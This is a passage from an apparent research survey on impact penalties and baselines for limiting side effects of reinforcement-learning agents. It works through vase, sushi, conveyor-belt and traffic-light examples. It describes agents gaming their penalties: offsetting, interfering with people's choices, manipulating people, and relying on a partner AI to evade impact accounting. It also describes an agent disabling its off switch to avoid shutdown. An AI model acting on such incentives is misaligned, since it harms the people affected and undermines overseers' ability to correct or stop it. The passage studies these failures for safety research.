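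However, the agent usually has options besides doing nothing. In the bystander case, it might have time to reach the other room and catch the vase, which would reduce its penalty by 0.9. The penalty then encourages a rescue that most people would welcome. But it also encourages the agent to take the sushi from the diner, because the formula treats a loss that people chose the same as one they would want to prevent.

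*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* uses this kind of comparison to define an incentive to interfere. It sets the task reward to zero and compares the policies available to the agent with a default policy, such as doing nothing. The agent has an incentive to interfere if any policy does better than the default on the side-effect term alone. Because the definition depends on differences between policies, the size of a penalty doesn't by itself determine whether there is an incentive.

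### Interference in other environments

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, found the same behavior in another grid world, where a pallet moves towards a human. They compared seven agents, and only the one using attainable utility preservation with the starting-state baseline stopped the pallet. They also point out that this baseline can penalize an agent for the movement of a clock's hands.

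*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) tested the baseline in a larger environment based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules. Some levels also contain "spawners", which create new living cells at random. Wainwright and Eckersley chose the starting-state baseline partly because the agent would not need a full simulation of its environment, and they penalized the agent for every cell that differed from the start. The agents performed much worse on levels with spawners. In an otherwise empty area, a penalized agent would destroy the spawners to stop new patterns from forming. The penalty made agents disturb the random patterns more than they did without it.

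Wainwright and Eckersley also found that large penalties soon after the start of each episode discouraged agents from starting new episodes. An agent could do little about the spawners' activity once it was in a level, but it could avoid the resulting penalty by not entering it.

### The starting state as evidence of what people want

The best case for this baseline rests on what the starting state may reveal about people's preferences, not on causation. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, point out that people have usually arranged a place to suit themselves before a robot arrives. If a vase in a busy room is still whole, the people there have probably taken care not to break it. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives the example of a robot that finds a spotless carpet on the way to its goal and can infer that people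 have been walking around it. If the starting state does show what people want, it makes sense to care about a broken vase no matter who broke it, and the penalty in the bystander case looks less like a mistake.

Shah and colleagues do not simply penalize departures from $s_0$, though. Their algorithm treats the starting state as the end of an unseen history in which a person, Alice, pursued her own goals. For each candidate reward function $\theta$, it calculates how likely Alice would have been to leave the world in this state, adding up all the histories $\tau$ that could have led there:

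$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\tau \text{ ending in } s_0} p(\tau \mid \theta)$$

It then looks for the reward function that best explains the starting state and combines it with the reward for the robot's task.

One of their tests had a toy train that ran along a track and would break if the robot stepped on it. A plain penalty on differences from the starting state led the robot to break the train immediately, because a broken train stays where it is. The new algorithm put no weight on the train's position, because that position did not help to explain the starting state, so the robot left the train alone.

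Krakovna and colleagues had expected this method to cause interference in changing environments, since it too relies on the starting state. The toy train is some evidence against that, but a train moves routinely, while a diner eats a dish of sushi only once, so an uneaten dish might look like one that people meant to keep.

The algorithm can also miss things that the plain penalty protects. In another test, the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken, so finding it intact was no evidence that she cared about it. The robot broke the vase when it used the algorithm but not when it used the plain penalty. It also avoided the vase when the algorithm allowed for Alice having started anywhere in the room. Shah and colleagues give the more serious example of oxygen in the atmosphere. People want it there, but they did not put it there, so the algorithm would not infer that they want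 it.

These tests relied on small environments with known dynamics and features chosen by hand. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) replaced the exact calculation with learned models. Their agents could reproduce a skill in a physics simulator from a single state.

Even if the starting state reflects what people want, it goes out of date because people keep arranging the world after the agent arrives, as the diner does by eating the sushi. Turner and colleagues write that the starting-state baseline assumes the world was well arranged at the outset, while the initial inaction baseline assumes that the processes already under way will arrange it well. Shah and colleagues think their observation about the starting state also explains the appeal of inaction, because an agent that acts is more likely to spoil a good starting state than one that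 does nothing. Naiff and Goel drop the starting-state baseline from their review because keeping the world that static seems undesirable. Lindner and colleagues report in their review that recent work mainly uses the two inaction baselines.

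## Comparing with a world in which the agent never acted

The initial inaction baseline is the state the world would be in now if the agent had never acted, so unlike the starting state, it changes along with the world. In the Sushi experiment, using this baseline stopped agents from taking the diner's dish.

The idea is older than relative reachability. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, were worried about a superintelligent AI that pursues a simple goal too thoroughly, for instance by shutting down the internet to filter spam. They proposed that such an AI should maximize

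$$U = u - \mu R$$

where $u$ scores the task, $R$ measures impact and $\mu$ is a weight. They put an upper limit on $u$ but not on $R$, so that success at the task could never pay for an enormous impact.

### A wire that might fail

Armstrong and Levinstein compare the world with one in which the AI never switched on. They imagine that the signal to start the AI travels along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. $X$ is the event that the signal gets through, and $\neg X$ is the event that the gas blocks it and the AI stays off. $X$ can be almost certain, because a probability conditional on $\neg X$ doesn't depend on how likely $\neg X$ is.

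The comparison has to ignore most of the detail in the world. A complete description would include whether the AI is running, so every completely described world would be impossible either given $X$ or given $\neg X$. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore choose millions or billions of varied measurements, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. The world vector $V_w$ lists their values in world $w$, and worlds with the same list count as the same. They call this coarse-graining. One version of the penalty is then

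$$R = \max_w \big| P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X) \big|$$

Suppose the only variable is whether a certain vase is broken. If the AI estimates the probability of a broken vase at 0.7 given $X$ and 0.1 given $\neg X$, then $R$ is 0.6.

The list has to exclude variables that are too closely tied to $X$, such as the AI's own electricity consumption. It could include the whole county's consumption if the AI's share is too small to distinguish from the noise. Hall similarly requires that cause and effect be wholly distinct.

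Taking the maximum can make the penalty far too small when there are many variables. Suppose that 30 variables are each as likely to be high as low, whatever the AI does, and that the AI is certain to break a vase that would otherwise stay whole. The 30 variables have about a billion combinations, so each possible list has a probability of at most about one in a billion, and $R$ can be no larger than that. The penalty is almost zero even though whether the vase breaks depends entirely on the AI. Adding up the differences over all the lists would avoid this. Armstrong and Levinstein offer the maximum only as an example and mention that softer versions could also work.

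### Conditional probability and dependence

$P(V_w \mid X)$ is the probability of $V_w$ given the information that $X$ happened. In a footnote, Armstrong and Levinstein say that a counterfactual comparison may be better for anyone interested in the causal consequences of $X$ rather than its "evidential impact", but they use conditional probability "for the sake of simplicity".

Because of this choice, $R$ can be large even when nothing depends on the AI. Suppose an earth tremor, with probability 0.001, would both block the signal and break a vase. Without a tremor, the gas blocks the signal with probability 0.001 and the vase stays whole. The AI never goes near the vase. If the signal got through, there was no tremor, so the probability of a broken vase given $X$ is 0. If the signal failed, a tremor is about as likely an explanation as the gas, so the probability given $\neg X$ is about 0.5.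 $R$ is therefore about 0.5, although switching the AI on or off would not have affected the vase.

A truly random wire rules this out. If the gas blocks the signal by pure chance, $X$ is unrelated to anything else that might affect the variables, like the coin toss that assigns patients to treatment in a medical trial. Any difference between the two probabilities is then a consequence of $X$. The penalty therefore measures dependence on $X$ only if whatever blocks the signal is independent of everything else that influences the variables. Otherwise, it may measure a correlation. In an earlier forum post, *The mathematics of reduced impact*, Armstrong had introduced a random event of this kind expressly to define a counterfactual.

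Even with a random wire, the engineers will probably try again if the signal fails, so the comparison world will soon contain a working AI. This is a backup case in which the backup is the same AI, started later. Most of what the AI does would have happened anyway, so its measured impact would be small. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest that designers could make the AI disregard these later attempts.

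*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) uses the causal comparison directly. It defines side effects with the notation $do(a)$, which means setting the agent's action to $a$ from outside instead of observing that the agent chose it. An action has side effects if setting it, rather than a null action, changes the probabilities of designated outside states in a way the agent cannot freely and instantly reverse. A contract fixes the null action in advance so that an operator can't later pick a comparison that makes its agent look harmless.

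### Never switched on, or present but idle

Krakovna and colleagues replaced the wire with a policy of taking the noop at every step. The baseline begins at the starting state, $s_0^{(0)} = s_0$, and the environment's own transition function generates the rest:

$$s_{t+1}^{(0)} \sim p\big(\cdot \mid s_t^{(0)}, a^{\text{noop}}\big)$$

This removes the tremor problem because the formula sets the agent's actions instead of conditioning on them. If the transitions are random, the baseline is a random variable.

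The two versions of inaction can still differ because, as Lindner and colleagues note, an agent can influence its environment merely by being there. For example, an idle robot standing between a rolling ball and a vase keeps the vase from breaking, but the vase would break if nobody had ever installed the robot. If the robot steps aside and the ball breaks the vase, the breakage depends on the robot's behavior compared with standing still, but not compared with never having been there.

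The difference is larger when the agent takes over a job from someone else. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent that takes control of a moving car from a human driver. If the agent then does nothing, the car probably crashes. The idle baseline therefore includes a wrecked car, so the penalty may not count damage that the agent does to the car. If nobody had deployed the agent, the human would presumably still be driving.

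Armstrong and Levinstein tried to reduce the effects of an AI's mere presence by putting it in a sealed box. The box is meant to hide whether the AI is on, so that people behave the same either way, and the penalty is meant to restrain the AI itself. Naiff and Goel suggest an empty string as the noop for an agent that outputs text. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* points out that in an environment without a noop, being switched off is hard to express as a policy.

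### Dependence on everything the agent did

The penalty $d(s_t; s_t^{(0)})$ applies Hall's test for dependence to the agent's whole course of action, treating it as one event. The formula does not include how the agent's actions led to the present state, so it does not measure production.

The vase cases bear this out, with the same values as before and a penalty only on losses.

| Case | Vase now | Vase if the agent had done nothing | Penalty |
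|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | Broken | Broken | 0 |
| Removed barrier | Broken | Whole | 0.9 |
| Bystander | Broken | Broken | 0 |
| Averted | Whole | Whole | 0 |

The penalty applies only in the removed-barrier case, the only one where the breakage depends on the agent. In the backup case, the agent receives no penalty for a breakage it produced.

Timing matters when the backup cause would have acted later than the agent, for example if the agent breaks the vase at step 2 and the cat would have broken it at step 5.

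| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase now | Whole | Broken | Broken | Broken | Broken | Broken |
| Vase if the agent had done nothing | Whole | Whole | Whole | Whole | Broken | Broken |
| Penalty | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

The penalties add up to 2.7. In a ten-step episode with no cat, the agent would be penalized at every step from 2 to 10, for a total of 8.1. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* counts this repeated penalty for a single action as a reason to prefer the stepwise baseline. The repetition makes sense for a measure of dependence, though, because at each penalized step the vase would have been whole without the agent. The penalty stops at step 5, although nothing has changed in the actual room or in the history of the breakage, so there would be no reason for a penalty on production to stop there.

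The forum post *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* considers an agent that builds a second agent to act for it. With the initial inaction baseline, the first agent is still penalized for the second agent's effects, because the second agent would not exist if the first had done nothing. This holds as long as the deviation measure describes the world, as the world vector does, and not the agent's own abilities.

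However, an agent can escape the penalty if a second agent already exists and would have done the same work. The wiki article *Low impact* describes two AIs that share a task, each ready to take over all of it if the other fails. Each calculates that the result would have been almost the same without it, so each assigns itself almost no impact, even though the result depends on the two of them together and may change the world a great deal.

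Armstrong and Levinstein deliberately use a related arrangement to get useful work out of low-impact AIs. An asteroid is heading for Earth, and two AIs, Alice and Bob, each calculate one of the two coordinates for aiming a laser at it. The designers make each AI care only about worlds in which the other is switched off. In those worlds the laser misses for lack of a second coordinate, so giving the correct one has little impact. Both AIs are in fact on, and the laser hits. The deflection depends on both answers, but neither AI is penalized for it, because the penalty measures what depends on each AI when the other is off. This works only if the AIs cannot detect each other. Armstrong and Levinstein expect the behavior of two such robots to become undefined if they meet.

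### The Vase experiment

Krakovna and colleagues built a grid world called Vase to show an unwanted behavior that the initial inaction baseline can encourage. A conveyor belt carries a vase that will fall off the end and break. The agent earns a reward of 50 for taking the vase off the belt, and the episode lasts 20 steps. The desired behavior is to take the vase off and then stay put. The unwanted behavior is to put the vase back on the belt after collecting the reward, and let it break. This is an example of offsetting, in which an agent undoes its earlier effect to lower its penalty.

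An agent with no penalty scored 0.98 on a scale where 1 stands for the desired behavior and 0 for offsetting. All the penalties with the starting-state baseline did well, since the vase was whole at the start and an agent that keeps it whole stays close to that state. All the penalties with the stepwise baseline did well too. The results with the initial inaction baseline were mixed:

| Deviation measure | Summary function | Discounted | Undiscounted |
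|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | None | Offset | Kept the vase safe |
| Relative reachability | Losses only | Offset | Kept the vase safe |
| Relative reachability | Absolute change | Offset | Offset |
| Attainable utility | Losses only | Sometimes offset | Not tested |
| Attainable utility | Absolute change | Offset | Not tested |

With discounting, a state counts as less reachable the more steps the agent needs to get there, while without it only whether the agent can get there matters. Krakovna and colleagues left out the undiscounted form of attainable utility because the learning did not converge, and they suspected that a convergence problem also caused its one mixed result.

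The formulas explain the rest of the pattern. In the inaction world, the vase has already broken, so the reachability of a state with a broken vase is about 1. Suppose an agent that has saved the vase would need four steps to put it back and let it break. With the experiment's discount factor of 0.99, the reachability is $0.99^4 \approx 0.96$, a loss of about 0.04. This small loss recurs at every step, and because the agent has already collected its reward, it can end the loss by putting the vase back without giving up any reward. Without discounting, both reachabilities are 1, so there is no loss to offset. The absolute-change versions also penalize the agent, with or without discounting, for gaining access to states with a whole vase, which it could not have reached if the vase had broken.

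### Why the agent breaks the vase it saved

When an agent offsets by putting the vase back on the belt, the breakage depends on that last act, because the vase would have stayed whole if the agent had done nothing instead. But the breakage does not depend on the agent's whole course of action. If the agent had done nothing from the start, the vase would still have fallen off the end of the belt and broken. The agent also helped to produce the breakage, because putting the vase on the belt started an unbroken chain of events that led to the fall.

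The initial inaction baseline measures only whether an outcome depends on the agent's whole course of action, so the penalty for the broken vase is zero once the vase is broken both in the actual world and in the world where the agent never acted. While the vase is safe, its survival does depend on the agent's whole course of action, so a formula that penalizes any change will penalize the rescue. Offsetting therefore results from measuring this kind of dependence accurately.

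Beckers and Vennekens's definition of causation separates the two levels in the same way. The vase would also have broken if the agent had left it alone throughout, so the agent's behavior as a whole, much like the flip of the railway switch, is not a cause. But putting the vase back is a cause, because the vase would have been safe if the agent had not done so.

Lindner and colleagues trace the problem to how designers write rewards. The task is meant to keep the vase from breaking, but the agent earns a reward only when it takes the vase off the belt. It earns nothing for the vase staying intact afterwards, and the penalty discourages that outcome. Krakovna's forum post on baselines proposes rewarding the agent in every state where the vase is intact, so that it would lose reward by putting the vase back. Lindner and colleagues object that a large enough reward for such states could lead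 the agent to ignore their side effects, that many tasks have no clear finished state, and that an agent with a continuing reward has a reason to resist being shut down.

Krakovna's post also suggests restarting the inaction baseline from the current state whenever the agent receives a reward, if rewards are rare enough. In the Vase environment, the comparison world would then begin with the vase off the belt, and the agent would be penalized for putting it back. This penalty measures what depends on the agent's actions since its last reward.

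Offsetting can be useful, as when an agent closes a door that it opened, but it can also do much more harm than breaking a vase. Naiff and Goel warn that reversing an old change may do severe harm, because people may have made decisions that relied on it. *Low impact* describes a hypothetical AI that cures cancer and then kills enough people to keep the annual death toll where it would have been. The penalty misses these killings if the only relevant variable is the total number of deaths, but if the variables record who is alive, each victim who would otherwise have lived counts as a difference.

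### Breakfast and the election

Large outcomes can also depend on an agent's minor actions. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a close election. Partly because breakfast is apricots instead of biscuits, the voter chooses Alice over Bob, and Alice wins by that one vote. The result depends on the breakfast, but Armstrong and Levinstein think it should not count as a high impact, because many minor things could have swung such a close election.

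The weather is similarly sensitive, so almost any action changes where later storms form. If the penalty includes every such difference, every action carries a very large penalty, and the agent can avoid it only by doing nothing. Lindner and colleagues expect the agent either to stay idle or, if the designer lowers the penalty's weight enough for it to act, to cause side effects that the penalty can't distinguish from chaotic changes. They consider this most serious when ordinary actions such as moving around have chaotic effects. If only unusual actions such as firing a weapon do, the agent can still work normally. *Low impact* describes what might happen if the agent acts anyway. Once it has disturbed the weather as much as possible, causing a hurricane on purpose adds nothing to its penalty.

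The same objection would apply to a penalty on production. A chain of events runs from the breakfast through the vote to Alice's victory, and even moving a thumb has a tiny gravitational effect on distant atoms.

Armstrong and Levinstein reply by combining coarse-graining with probabilities estimated in advance. Coarse-graining removes differences that nobody cares about, such as the exact position of each atom. Using probabilities estimated in advance keeps the AI from being penalized for large differences that nobody could have predicted. If Alice has a 50% chance of winning whichever breakfast the AI makes, $P(V_w \mid X)$ and $P(V_w \mid \neg X)$ are the same for the election, and the AI incurs no penalty even if the breakfast turns out to decide it.

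Armstrong explains in *The mathematics of reduced impact* that the order of the calculation matters. Suppose a hurricane will strike either the north or the south, each with a probability of 0.5, and that switching on the AI reshuffles the weather completely. The probability of a northern hurricane is 0.5 with or without the AI, so estimating the two probabilities first and then subtracting gives zero. But if the AI instead estimates how likely the hurricane is to strike a different place than it would have without the AI, the answer is 0.5, even though the AI cannot predict where it will strike. This second calculation measures whether the outcome itself depends on the AI, rather than only whether its probability does.

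Lindner and colleagues raise two problems with coarse-graining. First, it doesn't make the world any less sensitive, so chaotic effects can still show up in coarse variables such as the local weather. Second, an advanced AI might benefit from changing how it represents the world to predict it better, and the designers would then lose control over how coarse the variables are. Limiting its ability to predict is not a good solution, because an agent has to foresee side effects to avoid them.

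The probabilities also become less helpful as the AI gets better at prediction. If it can tell that apricots at breakfast will lead to Alice's election, her probability of winning is close to 1 with the apricots and close to 0 without them. A large penalty may then be appropriate, since the AI would be choosing the winner knowingly. But the AI might also be penalized for consequences that it foresees and does not want, and try to cancel them. A commenter on Armstrong's post predicted that an AI with a coarse-grained penalty would offset its effects on the whole world, using nanotechnology on a massive scale to force the world back onto the course it would have taken without the AI.

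*Low impact* raises the opposite worry, that an AI penalized only for foreseeable effects might release a poison as long as it did not know who would be hurt. Separate variables for each person might hardly change, but a variable for the total number of people poisoned would reflect the harm.

Lindner and colleagues nevertheless favor probabilities over a single imagined history. They credit Armstrong and Levinstein with arguing that probabilities suit the purpose better than counterfactuals, which is a stronger claim than the one in the footnote about simplicity. Their proposed penalty would measure the difference between $p(s_t \mid A)$ and $p(s_t \mid B)$, where $A$ is the sequence of actions the agent took and $B$ is the sequence the baseline prescribes. Each probability would be averaged over all the disturbances that do not come from the agent. As of 2021, they knew of no one who had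 built such a penalty.

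## Comparing with a world in which the agent skipped its last action

The initial inaction baseline encourages offsetting because it keeps comparing the present with a world that split off at the very start. The stepwise inaction baseline splits off again at every step. It takes the state the agent was actually in one step ago and replaces only the last action with a noop:

$$s_t^{(t-1)} \sim p\big(\cdot \mid s_{t-1}, a^{\text{noop}}\big)$$

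Turner and colleagues introduced this baseline to remove the incentive to offset. An agent that rescues a vase now incurs one penalty, when it does so, instead of one at every step. Afterwards the vase is safe in the baseline state too, so throwing it away would add a second penalty instead of preventing further ones. This is why Krakovna and colleagues saw no offsetting with this baseline in their Vase experiment.

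Turner and colleagues also wanted people to be able to respond to the agent. If a robot takes the last chair in a room and someone fetches another, the new chair is part of the next baseline state, so the robot has no reason to remove it. A commenter on *Overcoming clinginess in impact measures* warned that an agent that incurs no penalty for people's reactions has an incentive to manipulate people so that its effects come about through their actions.

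### Delayed effects and inaction rollouts

The simplest version of the penalty compares $s_t$ directly with $s_t^{(t-1)}$, and it can miss effects that take longer than one step to appear. Suppose the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, and the vase falls off the end and breaks two steps later. Just after the action, the vase is whole in both states, and the agent could still use it in either. Two steps later, the vase is broken in both states, because skipping only the latest action does not take it off the belt, so the agent is never penalized for breaking it.

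Inaction rollouts repair this. An inaction rollout is the predicted sequence of states if the agent does nothing from a given state onward. Krakovna and colleagues run one rollout from the actual state and another from the baseline state, and they replace each value $V_x(s)$ in the penalty with a rollout value:

$$RV_x(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k \, V_x\big(s^{+k}\big)$$

Here $s^{+k}$ is the state after $k$ noops from $s$. The weights $(1-\gamma)\gamma^k$ add up to 1, so the rollout value is a weighted average of the predicted future states, with nearer states counting for more. The table shows the calculation for the vase on the belt, with $\gamma = 0.9$. To keep the sums simple, a whole vase is now worth 1 and a broken one 0.

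| Noops so far | Weight | Value if the agent put the vase on the belt | Value if it skipped that action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.081 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 or more | 0.729 | 0 | 1 |
| Rollout value | | 0.19 | 1 |

The agent now incurs a penalty of 0.81 when it puts the vase on the belt. In general, the penalty for a breakage $n$ steps away is $\gamma^n$ times the penalty for an immediate one.

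Turner and colleagues compare the two rollouts at a single later step, which is easier to compute but misses anything that happens after that step. Their example of why rollouts are needed is an agent that will be shut down unless it disables its off switch within two steps. Value comes only from a reward of 1 for each step the agent stays on. If the agent disables the switch at the first step, a comparison without rollouts gives a penalty of only 1, because an agent that waited could still disable the switch at the next step. A comparison with actual shutdown would give $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 250 with their discount factor of 0.996. Their agent that learned without a model of its environment, and so without rollouts, failed the test based on this example.

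Lindner and colleagues object that an agent cannot finish what it has begun if the rollout consists only of noops. An agent that jumps, for example, cannot plan its landing, so the penalty for jumping includes a fall that the agent would never let happen. They propose continuing the rollout with another policy, such as the one the agent is following.

### Dependence on one action

Each of these penalties, taken alone, measures dependence. Like Hall's test, it holds the actual past fixed, removes one event and runs the altered state forward. But it removes only the agent's latest action and assumes the agent will do nothing afterwards. The next table shows the sum of the penalties over each of the four vase cases, ignoring the small reduction for delay. In the removed-barrier case, the ball reaches the vase a few steps after the agent lifts the box.

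| Case | No rollouts, losses only | Rollouts, losses only | Rollouts, absolute change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Removed barrier | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Bystander | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Averted | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The zero in the backup case shows that the penalty does not measure production, and with rollouts the penalty in the removed-barrier case is what a measure of dependence should give. The averted case does not fit this pattern. When the agent pushes the vase off the table, the rollout predicts a breakage that would not happen if the agent skipped the push, so the penalty is 1. The agent then catches the vase, but this does not cancel the earlier penalty. If the summary function takes absolute changes, the catch adds a second penalty, because it changes the predicted outcome again.

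### Adding up the penalties

The averted case suggests that a sum of such penalties need not measure dependence, even if each penalty does. We can work out what the sum does measure, though the derivation is ours and not from the papers on the baseline.

Assume a deterministic world in which values settle down once the agent stops acting. Let $W(s)$ be the value eventually reached if the agent does nothing from $s$ on. (The rollout value approaches $W$ as $\gamma$ approaches 1.) One more noop makes no difference to where a run of noops ends, so the baseline state $s_t^{(t-1)}$, which is one noop away from $s_{t-1}$, has the same $W$ as $s_{t-1}$. The difference at step $t$ is therefore $W(s_{t-1}) - W(s_t)$. If we add these differences over a run of $T$ steps, all the intermediate terms cancel:

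$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[W(s_{t-1}) - W(s_t)\big] = W(s_0) - W(s_T)$$

The initial inaction baseline gives the same difference at the end of the run, because its baseline state is reached from $s_0$ by $T$ noops and so has the value $W(s_0)$. As long as gains and losses keep their signs, the differences measured for single actions add up to the difference measured for everything the agent did.

An impact penalty does not keep the signs, however. It applies the summary function $f$ to each difference before adding, and the intermediate terms no longer cancel. The total then depends on the path the agent took and not only on where it started and finished. Take the agent that lifts a vase off the belt and later puts it back:

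| Action | $W$ before | $W$ after | Signed difference | Absolute change | Losses only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the vase off the belt | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Put it back | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The breakage does not depend on the agent's actions taken as a whole, so the signed total is 0. But the agent helped produce the breakage by putting the vase back, and when only losses count, it gets a penalty of 1 for that action. The losses-only formula therefore agrees here with a measure of what the agent produces.

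A designer can also choose a penalty that ignores the path the agent takes. In *All's Well That Ends Well*, Griffin, Skalse and colleagues (2022) prove that their total penalty depends only on the agent's final impact. As Naiff and Goel describe the formula, the penalty at each step is $\gamma d_{t+1} - d_t$, where $d_t$ is the distance from the baseline at step $t$. In the sum of the discounted penalties, everything cancels except the final term, $\gamma^T d_T$, so an agent that makes a mess and cleans it up completely has a total penalty of zero.

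### Chains of dependence

The stepwise total partly resembles David Lewis's proposal for dealing with preemption, which uses a chain of events that each depend on the one before. Both methods replace one large comparison with several small ones, and both can attribute to an agent an outcome that would have happened anyway.

But Lewis's links join events, whereas the stepwise penalty compares only the agent's own actions with noops. Suppose a cat is about to pounce on a vase but settles down when it sees the agent throw a ball. The ball breaks the vase a few steps before the cat would have. The breakage depends on the ball's flight, since the cat has given up, and the flight depends on the throw, so Lewis's chain makes the throw a cause. The throw also produces the breakage. Yet $W$ is 0 before the throw, when the cat was going to break the vase, and 0 after it. The penalty is therefore zero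 or, with a discounted rollout value, a small amount for breaking the vase early. The ball's flight is a link in the chain but isn't one of the agent's actions, so the penalty never checks whether the breakage depends on it.

The total doesn't count processes either. An agent that takes the vase off the belt and puts it back three times incurs a loss of 1 each time, so its total is 3 for a single broken vase. In the removed-barrier case, the agent incurs a penalty even though no process connects the agent to the breakage. The stepwise total resembles a measure of production only because it still includes earlier losses after the agent has made up for them, or after it has become clear that they made no difference overall.

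### A red light, an open door and a cup of coffee

Krakovna's forum post on baselines describes a car that has to reach point B along a straight road. Once the agent has accelerated, the car keeps moving at a constant speed, so a noop means driving on. Ahead is a red light, with a pedestrian crossing. Counting only the pedestrian's safety, with 1 for safe and 0 for hit, the totals are:

| Penalty | Drive on | Stop, then continue |
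|---|---|---|
| Stepwise with rollouts, losses only | 1 | 1 |
| Stepwise with rollouts, absolute change | 1 | 2 |
| Initial inaction, at the end of the run | 1 | 0 |

When the agent accelerates, the rollout predicts a collision, and the agent incurs the penalty immediately. After that, hitting the pedestrian is the default outcome and adds no further penalty. If the penalty counts only losses, stopping doesn't reduce it, so an agent that prefers to arrive sooner runs the light. Stopping even adds to the penalty if it counts absolute change.

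The penalty for accelerating fits neither sense of causing. An outcome has to occur before it can depend on an act or result from it through a chain of events, but here the penalty is the same whether or not a collision occurs. The penalty measures whether the agent set up a collision that would follow if the agent did nothing more.

Stuart Armstrong wrote in a comment on the post that a penalty needs to treat a dead pedestrian as bad and a pigeon flying off as fine. Krakovna replied that the baseline should give the agent an incentive to undo either effect, and that the deviation measure should give the pedestrian's death more weight.

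*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* gives a similar example, in which an agent has to open the front door to go to the store. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent incurs the penalty for the vase when it opens the door, so it has no incentive to close the door behind it. As in the removed-barrier case, the breakage depends on the agent opening the door, but the wind produces it. The initial inaction baseline would lead the agent to close the door, because the vase stays whole in a world where the agent never left home.

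Closing the door and stopping at the light are both kinds of offsetting that people want. Krakovna's post distinguishes desirable from undesirable offsetting by whether the effect being undone is part of the task. The agent should close the door because it opened it only to reach the store, but it should not put the vase back on the belt, because its task was to save the vase. The initial inaction baseline gives the agent an incentive for both kinds of offsetting, and the stepwise baseline removes both incentives.

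In the example of the coffee spilled on a winding road, the spill incurs no penalty because a noop would have crashed the car and spilled the coffee anyway. This is a backup case in which the agent's own driving created the backup. Suppose the car was parked when the agent took over. The coffee's $W$ falls from 1 to 0 when the agent sets off and stays at 0 while the agent drives, whether or not any coffee spills. If the coffee is still in the cup when the agent parks, $W$ rises to 1 again. A penalty on absolute change therefore totals 2 for a careful driver and only 1 for a driver who spills the coffee.

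Krakovna and colleagues suggest replacing the noop with a better default, such as following the road. The spill would then depend on the agent's action, because the coffee would have stayed in the cup if the car had followed the road. They add that such a default is hard to define without referring to the task. Lindner and colleagues similarly note that designing defaults by hand takes experts time and is not always feasible.

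### Proposed repairs

Krakovna's post recommends returning to the initial inaction baseline and rewarding the agent for as long as the task stays complete, to discourage the bad kind of offsetting. Lindner and colleagues' objections to such a reward apply here too. They conclude that offsetting is an unsolved problem and that the field needs a new baseline.

The post's other proposal is to restart the inaction baseline whenever the agent receives a reward, which works for the car, the shopper and the vase on the belt. The car earns its reward only at point B and the shopper only at the store. Until then, the penalty compares the outcome with a world in which neither set out, so both have a reason to undo the danger they created. Krakovna adds that the penalty still needs rollouts at each restart and at the end of the run, to catch effects that have yet to appear. The proposal also assumes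 that rewards are rare. If the designer gave the shopper a small reward for getting through the front door, the baseline would restart with the door open, and the shopper would no longer have an incentive to close it.

The agent can compute the stepwise baseline from the previous state alone, which is a practical advantage. The initial inaction baseline also requires the number of steps since the start, and standard reinforcement learning methods assume that rewards don't depend on this number. Krakovna suggests avoiding this problem by drawing a single baseline state at random from the inaction rollout, or by computing one penalty at the start that compares a rollout of the agent's policy with an inaction rollout. The second option needs a model of what every action does, while an inaction rollout needs only a model of what happens when the agent does nothing.

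Naiff and Goel consider a compromise in which the agent chooses a policy for the next $\tau$ steps and compares it with $\tau$ noops. The penalty then measures what depends on that block of actions. An agent whose block covers both opening and closing the door would have a reason to close it. The agent may also offset in unwanted ways within the block, and effects that appear after the block can escape the penalty. Still, Naiff and Goel expect short-term offsetting to do less harm than reversing old changes.

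Lindner and colleagues suggest a causal graph that would let the designer bar the agent from interfering with the direct consequences of reaching its goal, while leaving it free to undo everything else. They do not know how to extend this to tasks in which the agent earns reward gradually.

Their other suggestion, continuing the rollout with the agent's own policy, would only partly help at the red light. An agent that planned to stop would receive no penalty for accelerating, because the rollout would include the stop. But once the car was moving, a noop would still mean driving on, so the agent could change its plan and run the light without a penalty.

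### An agent that ties its own hands

Armstrong argued in another comment on Krakovna's post that the stepwise baseline makes an agent inconsistent over time, meaning that the agent would give up some reward now to restrict what it can do later, even though nobody else is trying to exploit its choices.

Suppose the penalty uses one source of value, a reward of 1 for pressing a red button, with a discount factor of 0.9. The agent's own goal doesn't involve the button, but its eight-step route starts five steps from the button, comes within one step of it and ends five steps away. The discounted reward for pressing the button rises from $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$ to 0.9 and falls back. If the penalty at each step is the absolute change in this value, the penalties add up to about 0.62.

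Now suppose the agent first locks itself out of pressing the button until 13 steps from now, without using up any time. The value drops to $0.9^{13} \approx 0.25$, which incurs a single penalty of about 0.34. After that, nothing on the route changes how soon the agent could press the button, because the lock would delay it at least as long as the walk would. By giving up an action it was never going to take, the agent lowers its total penalty by 0.28.

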